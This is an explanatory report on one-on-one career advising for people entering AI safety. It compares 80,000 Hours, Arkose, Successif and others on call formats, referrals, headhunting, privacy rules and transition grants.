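According to 80,000 Hours' 2026 advertisement, a large part of an adviser's work is deciding, during the conversation, which introduction or objection is most likely to change what the advisee does next. Advisees often know their own field better than the adviser does. Within a year, a new adviser should know two or three specialised areas well enough to disagree credibly with senior people in them. Advisers also have to judge which points not to pursue, and when a question would make someone stop talking.

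The simplest way to challenge someone's reasoning is to keep asking why. An adviser in Hoskin's thread said that people often give a reason for what they want to do that has little to do with their deepest priorities. When he asked why that reason mattered, they more or less had no answer. Advisers also repeatedly meet other weak assumptions. Some people believe they must have an impact immediately and take on an urgent problem they are badly placed to work on. Others think they have to sacrifice their health, or conclude after two rejections that they aren't good enough. Hoskin's colleagues suggested concluding little from rejections until an applicant has had ten without an interview, and admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary.

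Hutchinson found that 80,000 Hours' advisees tended to underrate themselves, so challenging them could be encouraging. One was happy working at a technology company and expected to move in a couple of years. Hutchinson suggested applying to DeepMind straight away, and the person applied and got a job. When people dismissed an important area because they felt no passion for it, she asked them to work out what kept them motivated day to day. She herself was motivated by not wanting to let her team down, which left many kinds of work open to her.

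Pushing advisees harder is riskier. Some of Hutchinson's advisees had good corporate jobs and hoped to hear that sustainability consulting was the right move. She told them it was hard to have much impact there and asked whether they had considered something quite different. One man soon took a job she thought would do far more good, and wrote to tell her the advising was medicine he hadn't wanted but needed. She worried that others went away disillusioned with 80,000 Hours as a whole. Grateful advisees are more likely to write than disillusioned ones, so a few such emails are weak evidence that frankness usually works.

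Advisers don't always recommend a career change. 80,000 Hours says it will tell people if it thinks they can do more good where they are. An adviser in the 2023 thread said she wouldn't usually press someone to work on another problem if they felt good about their role and progress, but she would explore alternatives with someone burnt out by AI safety work.

### Next steps and follow-up

Towards the end of the call, adviser and advisee agree on actions for the next week, month, six months and year, and write down when the advisee will take them. Hutchinson aimed to leave people with a ranked list of options, with the top two or three clear, and a way to test each one. If the best option was obvious, the test might be to apply for ten jobs. Someone earlier on might read an article about a problem, then another about jobs in that area, and then talk to someone who works in it. If the area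 no longer seemed promising, they would move on to the next option. Job applications can teach people a lot about a field, but the informative ones take so long that she recommended reading and conversations first.

The adviser then sends resources and any introductions. Advisees can write back later when they face a new decision. Hoskin, who had spoken to over 200 people in less than a year, said answering their emails took up a lot of her time. In 2023, 80,000 Hours also invited everyone to a chat workspace for former advisees. It now says an adviser will stay in touch "in some cases". It doesn't guarantee a second call, and prefers to offer one when something has changed, for instance when the advisee has finished a course or narrowed their options to two or three.

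80,000 Hours' advisers usually don't edit CVs, review cover letters or rehearse interviews. 80,000 Hours says that other services already do this, and that it wants advisees to help the world rather than win competitions in which one candidate's gain is another's loss. The second reason is reasonable when the candidates are about equally good, but weaker when a strong candidate interviews badly, because the employer also loses if it passes them over. Successif does help with applications and interviews.

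### Three other formats

80,000 Hours' calls begin with the advisee's values. Arkose could begin with the advisee's research, because it advised only people with machine-learning experience. Its calls covered five topics: catastrophic risks from AI, research directions related to the advisee's expertise, specific openings such as jobs and grants, feedback on any existing plans, and contact with an expert. Arkose kept a list of 41 experts and introduced advisees to those whose research interests clearly matched their own.

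| | Arkose | AI Safety Quest | Successif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2023 to June 2025 | Autumn 2025 | By mid-2025 |
| Format | One call for 96% of 311 people; 37 minutes on average, from 10 to 79 | 30-minute Navigation Calls | Over 400 sessions with more than 200 people, over weeks or months |
| Content | Five fixed topics | A map of areas to focus on; next steps | Strategy, applications, interviews, morale |
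| Afterwards | Check-ins on goals; help on request for six months | Contact with people who have similar interests or complementary skills | Regular progress check-ins; peer community |

The average call was within the 30 to 45 minutes that Arkose's founder, Vael Gates, had offered, but some calls fell well outside that range. Some of the people Arkose had invited by email probably accepted out of curiosity and needed only ten minutes, while a researcher with a half-formed project could easily use more than an hour. The topics were fixed, but someone new to the subject would need more time on the risks, and someone with a plan could go almost straight to feedback.

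AI Safety Quest's volunteers have less time and usually less knowledge. The organization says its "navigators" are typically not experts in AI safety. They need to be good at finding resources, listening and working out next steps with a newcomer. A caller can reasonably expect help finding a course, a local group or people to study with, but a volunteer who isn't an expert is badly placed to judge someone's research idea. A volunteer who takes four calls in a week and gives only the minimum three hours has an hour left for preparation, notes and learning about the field.

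Successif's advisers support people throughout their move into AI safety. They help with strategy, taking account of the advisee's family, finances and where they can live, and they set tasks and check on progress. They also comment on application materials, hold mock interviews and help people prepare for conferences. Successif says its advisers don't apply or network on an advisee's behalf, can't promise a job and aren't trained as therapists.

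Successif's advisees averaged about two sessions each, but the number probably varied widely. For example, if 50 of 200 people had five sessions each and the other 150 had one each, the average would still be two. Some of Successif's advisees may therefore have had much the same experience as Arkose's.

### One session or several

The main argument for offering each person a single call is that advisers can reach more people. Successif could have spoken to 400 people instead of 200 if everyone had come once. A second session is justified only if it does more good than a first session with someone new, and the first session probably provides the most new information. Written material also reduces the need for long conversations. According to Vaidehi's excerpts, 80,000 Hours at first researched a person's situation, talked to them for several hours, did more research and came back with an answer.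 It wrote up many of these cases, and once it had a broad body of research, it switched to conversations of about an hour that advisers could repeat with many people.

Hutchinson expected most of the value of a call to come from small changes to a plan, for example after the adviser suggested someone who knew about better jobs. One conversation can prompt such changes, but it can't do much about problems that begin after the call.

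Successif describes many problems that newcomers face. They often don't know where to start, and they lose heart when a few applications and conversations lead to nothing. People who were experts in their old field suddenly feel that they know nothing important, and lose confidence in skills that would transfer well. Some think they are too old or not clever enough, or that they have nothing to contribute. Successif's advisers ask repeatedly why they believe this and often find little evidence for it. Others feel guilty towards their family, colleagues or employer, or worry about money and moving house. Women and people from other underrepresented groups may also find the field white and male-dominated, which Successif regards as a real obstacle that the right contacts can reduce.

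Rejection is the most predictable difficulty. Successif says that a single position can attract hundreds of applicants, sometimes over a thousand. One of its advisees set monthly targets of five rejected applications and five unanswered LinkedIn messages, so that each one counted as progress. Another talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable role through a referral from one of those conversations. An adviser can warn on a first call that this may happen, but the advisee will need encouragement months later.

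Regular sessions also make avoidance easier to notice. Successif has seen people keep studying because a course feels safer than applying for jobs or asking strangers for help. They may complete everything on the plan from their first call without doing either. An adviser who sees them a month later can ask how many applications they have sent. Successif suggests producing work that others can see, such as replicating a paper or volunteering. One advisee volunteered for four organisations, none of which had advertised a position. The commitments ranged from a single two-hour workshop to an hour a week for three months, and the advisee was eventually invited to join an advisory board.

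Goal-setting check-ins let Arkose keep in touch with many people and offer them some accountability without holding many more meetings. Of the people it advised, 114 (37%) set goals, while only about 12 had a second or third call. Some of the 114 will not have reached their goals. A goal-setting programme also attracts people who are already inclined to act, so a high success rate wouldn't prove that the check-ins caused it.

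One call and a follow-up email are usually enough for someone who lacks information. Several sessions make more sense for someone who knows what to do but isn't doing it, or who is in a long job search. A friend can provide part of this ongoing support. Hutchinson once had a manager who left her largely alone, so she and a friend who ran an organisation questioned each other's plans and held each other to them.

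### A post addressed to people who had lost their jobs

On 22 May 2026 a former Google employee published a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn, separately from her funded work organising an effective altruism group in San Francisco. The post brought 27 call bookings, all within 24 hours, according to *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*. She then replaced her calendar with an intake form, which 13 people filled in. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gave her a small grant to run the post as an advertisement for 12 days. By 2 June she had held about 11 of the 27 calls. Some people had cancelled or not turned up, and others had booked later dates. One caller didn't remember why they had booked.

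She sorted people by how far they had already come:

- stage 1: no background in AI safety;
- stage 1.5: a neighbouring field, such as ethics or trust and safety, the work of preventing abuse on online platforms;
- stage 2: had read a book or an 80,000 Hours article on the subject, or seen a video;
- stage 3: had applied to BlueDot;
- stage 4: had applied for jobs through 80,000 Hours.

She had expected mainly stage 2 callers, whom she could direct to programmes, local groups or contacts. Instead she spent many of the calls explaining what AI safety was. Callers from trust and safety saw it as an extension of their own work, such as stopping a model from producing content that breaks the rules. One father had read about a teenager's suicide and wanted to know how to catch such harms. She concluded that using an intake form from the start would have given her a better-defined audience.

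The stages measure familiarity with the field rather than skill, so a very capable engineer could be at stage 1. She used a separate ranking to decide how much time to give people after the call. Two "bronze" callers would hear from her if something suitable came up. A "silver" caller in New York, whom she had put in touch with a local organiser during the call, might get a message a month later. Two "gold" callers would get monthly check-ins and active coaching.

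Both gold callers received follow-up emails listing resources in order of priority. One was a senior, self-motivated professional in Berkeley at stage 2. The other lived in London and had reached stage 4. The London email gave these steps:

1. Sign up for coaching with EA UK, the British effective altruism organisation, which would know best how to connect the caller locally.
2. After the coaching, ask for advice on a career transition grant (money to live on while studying or looking for work), bearing in mind that the answer might be to wait for a more concrete theory of change.
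3. Meet the AI safety community in London.
4. Apply to a bootcamp run by the Centre for Effective Altruism or to the High Impact Professionals accelerator.
5. Read some articles on the difficulties of changing career.
6. Send her the answers from the BlueDot application, or any later one, so that she could look for the problem.
7. Read a guide to coping with the prospect of catastrophe, for its advice on forming one's own views.
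8. Look at a programme on access to AI run by the charity Evidence Action, in case it was of interest.

Eight steps are a lot, but the order makes them manageable. The caller could start with the first, which the second depends on, and ignore the rest for two weeks. The steps have no dates, unlike the plans that 80,000 Hours' advisers ask for. The sixth may be too low on the list. Someone at stage 4 has already applied for things, and another person's view of why an application failed could help them more than further reading.

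By July she reported that one mid-career programme manager had been accepted for a security residency in Las Vegas and that a candidate for an operations job had reached the final interviews. She had also made five introductions, and at least five people had applied to BlueDot because of her. Some of these people might have taken the same steps without her, so these results are an upper limit on what the calls achieved. She still wondered whether one-on-one conversations were worthwhile for people who came away only mildly interested, and whether people between programmes and jobs needed monthly coaching.

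### How calls go wrong

A common failure is an email full of links in no particular order. The LinkedIn author had a similar problem on a call with a software engineer. She opened her own published guide to the field and saw that it was far too much for someone who didn't yet know how people get into AI safety. 80,000 Hours' job board was also too much for a senior product manager, even after she filtered it by seniority. She made a simpler outline to talk through instead. An advisee can spot the problem soon after a call by trying to name the first thing they will do. If they have 15 open tabs and can't say which matters most, they should ask the adviser for the top two.

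Advisers also run into the limits of their knowledge. 80,000 Hours holds that any of its advisers can talk to anybody about any career, because their main value is in helping people make large decisions and correcting misconceptions. Hutchinson's experience partly contradicts this. She found it easier to get people to move into global priorities research than into other areas, largely because she knew which jobs existed there and whom to talk to. Outside the areas they know well, advisers may fall back on generalities. If an advisee asks which teams work on a topic and hears only that the topic is important, the adviser has probably reached that limit. A good adviser will say so and suggest someone else to talk to.

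Outdated information is harder to notice, because an adviser may give it confidently. One adviser in Hoskin's thread admitted underestimating how hard it was to get a technical safety job and overestimating acceptance rates until a colleague pointed it out. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025) argues that such mistakes matter most for mid-career professionals, who give up more by switching, and includes a small calculator that people can use to evaluate their own plans. Advisees can ask when the adviser last spoke to someone at the organisation they are discussing, and can check deadlines and entry requirements themselves.

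Calls can also fail when advisees want the adviser to decide for them. Hutchinson met people who expected answers from her, and some were annoyed that she offered only considerations. Two reasonable but different replies to a question in the 2025 *AMA* show why deferring to one adviser is unwise. A semi-retired vet who donated about $40,000 a year and wanted to end factory farming asked how much she would have to give to justify not retraining for direct work. One adviser guessed that founding an effective organisation would do more good than her donations, perhaps much more. Another thought she should probably keep donating, and pointed out that an hour on a welfare standards committee might achieve a lot.

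One participant in Hoskin's thread worried that advisees would feel pressed towards something that didn't suit them and would keep quiet about it, because the same adviser could recommend them to employers. The former manager replied that advisees' careers were not at risk, that advisers could usually tell when someone was saying what they thought an adviser wanted to hear, and that calls relieved pressure more often than they added to it. If an advisee convinced an adviser that they loved a role they secretly disliked, the advice would be bad and the adviser couldn't be blamed. This is fair to the adviser, but the advisee still bears the risk. An advisee may be deferring if the only reason they can give for a plan is that the adviser recommended it.

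Hutchinson said the hardest cases were people who went along happily with a discussion of values and then wrote in their feedback that it would have been better to move on sooner. 80,000 Hours recorded most calls in 2023, with permission, and colleagues listened to some of them. One colleague thought the former manager had sounded a little like a teacher, and another thought an advisee might have felt intimidated at the start. In its 2026 advertisement, 80,000 Hours said it expects advisers to report their own bad calls, since managers can't sit in on everything. In 2023, the feedback form sent straight after a call wasn't anonymous, because its timing could have identified the advisee, but later surveys let people withhold their names.

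## Referral to employers, funders and researchers

An advisee often leaves the call with something to follow up. The adviser may have pointed out a vacancy, suggested a grant, offered an introduction, or asked to share the advisee's details with headhunters. These differ in how much another person learns about the advisee and how much that person relies on the adviser's judgement.

### Pointing to a vacancy

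An adviser who mentions a vacancy needs to know that it is still open and roughly what the employer wants. The advisee doesn't need to give consent, because the adviser shares no information about them, and the employer just has one more application to read. 80,000 Hours has a public job board and an AI advisor that recommends jobs from it to anyone, so a human adviser helps only by knowing more than the advertisement contains. 80,000 Hours says it has such knowledge, for example of where someone's background is most needed, because it works closely with organisations dealing with AI risk. Rosie Campbell writes in one of its testimonials that advising led directly to her job as assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

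### Introductions

Before introducing two people, the adviser has to know what each of them wants. Suppose a lawyer wants to know what day-to-day work on AI liability involves. The adviser sends someone at a policy institute two sentences about the lawyer and the question, and introduces them once that person agrees. The lawyer has to accept that a stranger will read those two sentences, and can reasonably ask what they will contain. The person at the institute gives up half an hour and may meet a future colleague. If the lawyer arrives without questions, that person will be slower to answer the adviser's next email.

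Referrals from advisers can save hiring managers time. In *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, one manager says they typically spend 50 to 60 hours hiring a direct report, and expects colleagues to spend about as much again between them. An adviser who has listened to a candidate reason for 45 minutes can save some of those 100 to 120 hours, mostly during CV screening, when the manager has little time for each candidate. An introduction saves less time after that, because a careful employer will still interview the candidate and set a work test.

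As of late November 2026, 80,000 Hours says on its advising page that it made over 1,500 introductions "last year", presumably 2025, to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators. At about 2,000 calls a year, that would be about three introductions for every four calls. The team may have been a different size in 2025, though, and some advisees probably received several introductions and others none. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many of the introductions led to a meeting or a job.

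The total of 1,500 probably leaves out headhunting. According to a staff post from summer 2026, hiring managers contacted about three times as many of 80,000 Hours' recommended candidates in the latest quarter as usual, and the organization's advertisements cite more than 2,000 contacts for that quarter. At that rate, there would be nearly 700 contacts in a typical quarter and about 2,700 in a typical year, well above 1,500.

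Arkose's advisers did not have to know every research area, because they could refer people to Arkose's 41 experts. Arkose protected the experts' time by making introductions only where research interests clearly matched. Introducing each of its 311 advisees to one expert would have meant a manageable average of about eight per expert over 18 months, but experts on popular topics would have had many more. The drawback is that people who had not yet settled on a research interest were the least likely to get an introduction, although talking to a researcher might have helped them choose.

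Arkose also published a database of researchers, especially professors, interested in AI safety. It shows whether they are looking for doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. A student can search it and write to a professor without anyone's recommendation, so the professor learns only what the student chooses to write. When Arkose closed in 2025, it expected the database to stay online but be updated less often. Professors' openings change from year to year, so anyone using it now should check the professor's own page before writing.

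### Passing a name to headhunters

Headhunters who have an advisee's details may tell them about a job months after the call. At 80,000 Hours, headhunting grew partly out of advising. In its 2023 advertisement *Open positions*, the organisation sought a headhunting lead who would draw on the network its advisers had built. The lead would report to the director of the advising team, and coordinate with the advisers and the job board so that promising people heard about important vacancies. By 2026 headhunting was a separate team within career services, alongside advising, the job board and AI products. 80,000 Hours says these teams tell each other what they are seeing in the field. For example, a headhunter who can't fill a job can tell the advisers what the employer needs, and they can mention it on their next calls.

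80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, an advertisement from summer 2026, describes how a typical search works:

1. The headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes, or reads the manager's feedback on an earlier list.
2. The headhunter uses a language model to write and adjust a rubric for judging how well candidates fit the job.
3. An AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates.
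4. The headhunter looks at the top 100 to 300, picks out those worth sending and adds any other suitable people.
5. The hiring manager contacts people on the list and invites them to apply or to suggest someone else.

The whole process takes the headhunter two to five hours. A headhunter who reviews 200 profiles in three hours has less than a minute for each, which is too little to make up for a sparse record. An advisee who has changed direction since the call should tell their adviser, because the database may still describe the old plan.

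80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, another advertisement from that summer, estimates a one in six chance that the person an employer eventually hires is among the candidates 80,000 Hours sent. Roughly half of eventual hires were never in the database, rising to nearly two-thirds for the highest-priority searches. If half of all eventual hires are in the database and a sixth are among the candidates sent, the search finds only about a third of the eventual hires in the database. 80,000 Hours says it can miss them because it doesn't know enough about their experience, strengths or interests.

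Advisees contacted by a hiring manager who found them this way are unlikely to get the job. The 2,000 contacts came from 187 searches for 79 organisations, or about 11 per search. If every search ended in a hire and one in six hires came from the list, the list would have produced about 31 hires, or one for every 65 contacts. The real odds are probably lower, because employers leave some jobs unfilled. 80,000 Hours says the service has helped to place more than 40 people since 2025.

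Employers pay nothing to learn of candidates they might never have heard of, but they spend time on referrals and may approach people who aren't interested. 80,000 Hours wants to reduce this risk by recording which kinds of role a person would consider, and other things a CV rarely shows, such as where they thrive. An advising call is an obvious place to learn this. According to the advertisement, the new database lead will work with the advising and job board teams on ways to collect "useful, shareable candidate information" while people use the services.

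Under its *Website Privacy Notice*, last updated in May 2026, 80,000 Hours may suggest an advisee to another organisation or an expert only with the advisee's explicit consent. It promises to share information only with people it trusts, to avoid passing on sensitive or unnecessary details, and never to accept payment for sharing. It asks recipients to contact advisees only about opportunities that suit them particularly well, and to keep them off mass mailing lists. Within 80,000 Hours, an advisee's information can be shared by default. Advisees can ask by email to keep some or all of it between themselves and their adviser, but legal or safeguarding duties can override the request. 80,000 Hours also uses AI systems to transcribe calls and to write notes on candidates for hiring managers.

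The new notice's promise of explicit consent is stricter than the previous rule. Under 80,000 Hours' *Recruiting terms & privacy policy* (2019), which applied until July 2025, anyone who applied for or used the service consented by doing so, and 80,000 Hours could send their details directly to an employer it thought would suit them. In the new notice's table of legal grounds, however, 80,000 Hours relies mainly on its own "legitimate interests" for assessing people and suggesting them for jobs, and on consent chiefly for sensitive information. The promise of explicit consent appears in the passage on people who use the advising service or apply for a job at 80,000 Hours, so someone whose profile headhunters found on LinkedIn can't tell whether it covers them.

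High Impact Professionals, a service for experienced people, lets candidates decide whether to appear in its directory. *More Sharing of Top Candidates* (2025) explains how organisations can use the directory to help strong applicants they didn't hire. The organisation sends these applicants a private link, which they can use to add themselves. The directory had over 200 such candidates from more than 40 organisations. Employers who search it know that another organisation thought highly of these people. The directory can't include anyone who ignores the link, whereas a headhunter can approach people who weren't looking for a job.

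### Successif's matching of people to openings

Successif described its approach in autumn 2023, when it launched its AI programme. Staff read organisations' strategy documents, interviewed people who worked in AI and followed legal, political and technical developments to find the jobs that could do most to reduce risks from AI. For each type of job, Successif recorded the tasks, the skills and background required, the organisations where the work would matter most, common interview questions and a way to assess whether a candidate was suitable. An adviser with this record could compare an advisee with a job before an employer advertised it.

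Successif also invited organisations working on AI to describe projects they had never hired for because the work needed unusual skills, and offered to find someone who had them. The adviser must understand such a project well enough to explain it, and the advisee must be willing to take work that may be short or loosely defined. The employer gets work done that it would otherwise have left undone, but must fund and supervise it. Successif offered ordinary headhunting for hard-to-fill jobs too, and suggested that its trainees could take on organisations' research ideas as final projects, which would let both sides try working together before any job offer.

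Successif keeps part of this research private to avoid helping people who are indifferent to impact. That reason makes most sense for interview questions, since anyone can learn good answers to them. It makes less sense for the list of required skills, because an employer who wants good applicants would usually want those skills to be widely known. Withholding the list also hurts committed people whom Successif doesn't advise. The candidates it does advise can practise the questions in mock interviews, so an employer learns less from their answers than from other candidates' answers.

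### Grants for advisees

An adviser who suggests a career transition grant needs to know whether each funder currently pays for study, research or a job search, because this affects whether an application is worth writing. The advisee usually has to describe a plan and a budget, and may have to let the funder contact a referee. The funder gets an applicant who has already discussed the plan with someone, but risks paying for a career change that never happens. The table shows the programmes' terms in late 2026, though some funders do not state every detail.

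| Programme | Typical size | What it covers | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | Full-time personal moves into AI safety or biosecurity | About 2 weeks |
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Projects, learning, events and travel, including time and living costs | About 5 days |
| Coefficient Giving, career development and transition funding | Not stated | Any career stage; graduate study and professional training among other activities | Aims for 6 weeks |
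| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | Early-stage projects by individuals and organisations | Aims to respond quickly |

BlueDot asks for the most commitment. According to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, recipients must work on the transition full time, send brief weekly updates and attend regular check-ins. They also get advice and, where BlueDot can help, introductions, so the grant includes a form of coaching. If they find a full-time job before the grant ends, they return the remaining money. As of mid-November 2026, BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000.

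Applicants for BlueDot funding have to show what the money would improve, but not that they could never change careers without it. They also need evidence of recent action, such as research, organising or achievements in a comparable field. BlueDot generally doesn't pay for master's degrees or doctorates, and it can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China. An adviser with advisees around the world should check whether an advisee's country is excluded before the advisee spends 45 minutes on the form.

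Someone who isn't ready to leave a job can apply for a smaller grant. BlueDot's *Grants* lists its programmes and says applicants need neither a BlueDot course nor a fixed career plan. By late November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,359 Rapid Grants worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200. According to BlueDot, these can pay for a person's time, living costs or conference travel, and the application takes about 15 minutes. For many advisees a Rapid Grant is the better first request, because a month of paid work on a project produces the evidence that the larger grant requires.

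Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, is the largest funder of work on catastrophic risks. Its *Apply for Funding* lists career development and transition funding among its open programmes. This funding supports graduate study, so advisers can refer people there if BlueDot turns them away because they want a degree. The 2025 version, Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding*, asked applicants to explain how the activity would lead to a career in which they could reduce catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy accepted that the plan might well fail, but wanted to see critical and fairly detailed thinking about it. An adviser can help a great deal with this part of an application.

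In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks but make the final decisions itself. During that period, the same evaluators may have assessed a person's applications to both funders, so a second rejection was less informative than it seemed.

For years, many people who wanted a grant of this kind would have tried the Long-Term Future Fund. *Funding*, a directory last updated on 19 March 2026, still listed it as accepting applications. EA Funds has since closed it, so advisers can no longer refer people there. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with a seed grant of about $1 million, according to the launch announcement. Individuals can apply, but EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes grants for new projects and does not mention living costs during a job search. At the fund's typical grant sizes, $1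 million would pay for 7 to 100 grants, so unless the fund raises more, it can only partly replace the old one for job seekers.

The March directory also lists smaller funding options for individuals. The Center on Long-Term Risk funds projects and people working to prevent outcomes with the worst suffering, and the Vista Institute for AI Policy sponsors research by students and recent graduates. Both were accepting applications at the time.

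80,000 Hours sometimes helps advisees with money too. Zac Kenton, whom it had introduced to researchers, also credits it with helping him win a grant for AI safety research. More recently it has made small grants of its own. In its 2026 advertisement for advisers, it offered new staff the chance to work out when a small grant "unblocks" a career move, find such cases and assess the grants it had already made. It did not give the amounts or name the recipients. Such grants could be very good value if someone can't afford a few thousand pounds for, say, a conference trip or a month without pay, but in mid-2026 80,000 Hours was still looking for someone to find out whether its own had worked.

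### Weak candidates and safe ones

An adviser's recommendation helps a candidate only if employers trust it. Suppose an adviser can introduce one of two people to a hiring manager. An engineer from a well-known company has a 50% chance of getting the job if she applies alone and 55% with an introduction. A former civil servant who taught himself the subject has a 2% chance alone, because the employer would probably discard his CV, and 15% with an introduction. In this invented example, an introduction adds 13 percentage points to the civil servant's chances and 5 to the engineer's, but he would still have an 85% chance of rejection. After a few such candidates, the manager may stop answering the adviser.

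An adviser who worries about this will recommend people like the engineer. Employers will be pleased, but the introductions will change very little, because those candidates would have done well anyway. The same doubt applies to 80,000 Hours' one-in-six estimate, which counts any hire who was on the list, even one who would have applied without hearing from anyone.

Advisers can recommend unusual people and keep employers' trust if they say how sure they are. For example, an adviser might tell a hiring manager, "I think she could do this job, but she has never managed anyone, and I have only spoken to her once." Advisers can arrange half-hour conversations about the field for many more people than they can recommend for final interviews, because a conversation is a much smaller favour. Arkose's introductions to its experts were mostly small requests of this kind.

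### Serving both sides

A commercial recruitment agency usually earns its fee from the employer when a candidate accepts the job, which creates a conflict of interest. 80,000 Hours removes this conflict by promising never to take payment for sharing people's information, the most important safeguard that any of these services states. There is still some pressure to fill jobs, because 80,000 Hours expects a new headhunter to place several people within a year and to build relationships in which hiring managers want to use the service for most of their vacancies, even though an adviser is supposed to tell people when they would do more good by staying where they are. If 79 organisations ask an adviser's colleagues for staff in one quarter, the adviser will hear a lot about those organisations' needs and little about employers that never asked, and can unintentionally start to favour those organisations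 when giving advice.

Candour is harder to protect, because a good call depends on the advisee admitting doubts that a hiring manager would also like to know about, such as being close to burnout or disliking management. Hoskin's colleagues told a worried participant in 2023 that what people said on calls would not put their careers at risk. 80,000 Hours' rules on consent and sensitive details support that assurance, and an advisee who is still uneasy can ask for confidentiality, preferably before the call.

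80,000 Hours may also learn from employers whether the people it referred reached an interview, a work test or a job offer, usually as totals but occasionally with names. It uses this to improve its recommendations, and without it advisers would not find out which of their judgements were wrong. But a bad interview at one organisation could make 80,000 Hours less likely to suggest the same person to another, and the candidate might not know why the messages had stopped. Under British data protection law, people can ask 80,000 Hours for a copy of their data and ask for it to be corrected or deleted. They can also withdraw their consent, although this doesn't undo what has already been shared. 80,000 Hours also wants staff to be able to say where each important source of data came from and whether they would be comfortable explaining its use to the person concerned. In summer 2026 it was still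 hiring someone to improve the framework for this.

Grants can create the same difficulty. A BlueDot grant recipient discusses progress with a contact there, and together they decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. BlueDot says it expects plans to change, which should make it easier to admit that a plan is failing, but the recipient is still talking to the organisation that covers their living costs. If 80,000 Hours expands its own grants, its advisees will have a similar reason to sound more certain than they are.

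## Who gives the advice, from paid staff to volunteers and AI

80,000 Hours pays its advisers, while AI Safety Quest trains volunteers. Anyone who doesn't want to wait for either can ask 80,000 Hours' AI advisor, a chatbot. People with the same question may therefore get advice from a former policy professional, someone who changed careers last year, or a language model.

### Paid advisers

In an advertisement that closed on 2 June 2026, 80,000 Hours sought up to three more advisers, especially people with a track record in research, policy, operations, entrepreneurship or grantmaking. Applicants needed a strong understanding of effective altruism and of the organisations working on AI safety. They also had to know at least one area well enough for a specialist to take them seriously. Biosecurity specialists could apply if they were willing to learn the rest. Advising or coaching experience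 was only a plus, and 80,000 Hours said it had hired strong advisers without it.

Advisers now seem to be expected to know more about the fields they discuss. Huon Porteous, a former adviser who now directs career services at 80,000 Hours, once told a prospective applicant that advising was a generalist job and didn't require academic or professional experience in a priority area. He had learned most of the background himself from years of listening to the 80,000 Hours podcast. A higher standard makes sense now that 80,000 Hours prefers experienced advisees. A student choosing between degree subjects may need only someone who reasons well, but an official who already works on AI policy will soon notice if the adviser has learned about the field only from podcasts. However, people who know a field that well can usually work in it, so 80,000 Hours has to convince them that several hundred conversations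 a year would do more good than their own research or policy work.

80,000 Hours said the hiring process was likely to include interviews, a work test or a live advising session with a current adviser (possibly both), and a multi-day assessment, preferably in person. It pays for the work test and the multi-day assessment if the applicant's location and right to work allow it. It doesn't explain how the live session works, but presumably the applicant advises someone while an adviser watches or plays the advisee. This would test quick judgement, which a CV can't show. One good session is limited evidence, though, because the job involves ten or more such calls a week. The multi-day assessment should show more about how an applicant copes when tired.

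80,000 Hours describes its advisers as a "portfolio" and doesn't expect any one of them to be strong at everything. They all need analytical skill, clear communication, self-direction and knowledge of at least one priority area, but their backgrounds can differ widely. 80,000 Hours named five advisers in late November 2026. The table's last column is a guess based on their short biographies.

| Adviser | Background | Might suit |
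|---|---|---|
| Laura González Salmerón | Three years as an investment analyst; earlier a doctoral student at Oxford, studying science and technology in fiction | People leaving finance or academia |
| Sudhanshu Kasewa | Consultant, soft-skills trainer, research engineer at a startup, doctoral student in robotics | Engineers and machine-learning staff |
| Carrick Flynn | Yale law degree; work on human rights, public health, biosecurity, politics and emerging technology | Lawyers and people heading for policy |
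| Emily Dardaman | Two years advising management consultants on impactful jobs; AI risk research at the think tank of BCG, a consulting firm | Consultants and managers |
| Jack Rafferty | Founded and ran LEEP, a charity that prevents lead poisoning; policy work with over a dozen governments; philanthropy advice | Founders and senior charity staff |

Rafferty is the newest adviser, since 80,000 Hours named only the other four in early September. None of the biographies mentions a job on a technical AI safety team. A researcher choosing between two research agendas will probably get more from an introduction than from the adviser's own opinion.

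Advisers' varied backgrounds help only if advisees choose their adviser well. Advisees may be drawn to someone who has done their current job. That adviser will understand what they would be giving up, but may know less about the work they want to move into. A consultant who hopes to work in government might learn more from Flynn than from Dardaman. Advisees who can't tell from the short biographies who knows that work best could email 80,000 Hours and ask.

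80,000 Hours suggested that new advisers might also take charge of part of the programme, such as outreach, evaluating whether advising works, grantmaking, or experiments with group sessions or new forms of coaching. Whoever runs outreach would decide how selective to be in offering calls, so one adviser's judgement could affect everyone who applies.

This work has to fit into the about two days a week that calls leave free. 80,000 Hours also lets advisers spend 10% of their time on self-development, or four hours of a 40-hour week. An adviser who uses all of it has nine hours left after twelve calls, or 13.5 after ten, to run a project and get to know specialists and hiring managers. An adviser who evaluates the programme would also be judging their own calls, although they would know better than an outsider which feedback to distrust.

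### Small teams

Successif expects one person to do work that 80,000 Hours divides between advisers and headhunters. It advertised for a full-time biosecurity adviser, with applications closing on 6 September 2026. According to the AI-written summary on the effective altruism website's *Opportunities Board*, the adviser would guide mid-career and senior professionals, build relationships with biosecurity organisations and connect the two. The adviser would also help create workshops and represent the programme at events. Someone who talks to both candidates and employers can tell candidates what employers want without a database or a meeting between teams. But that person has less time for calls, and Successif may lose its contacts in the field when they leave.

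Successif doesn't appear to publish a current staff list, so it is unclear how many advisers it has. The vacancy suggests that it is widening its one-on-one work again after reserving most of it for AI in 2023. It also pays people for small pieces of work. In February 2026, it hoped to find a part-time application scorer within about a week, and planned to give shortlisted candidates a work test even for this small job.

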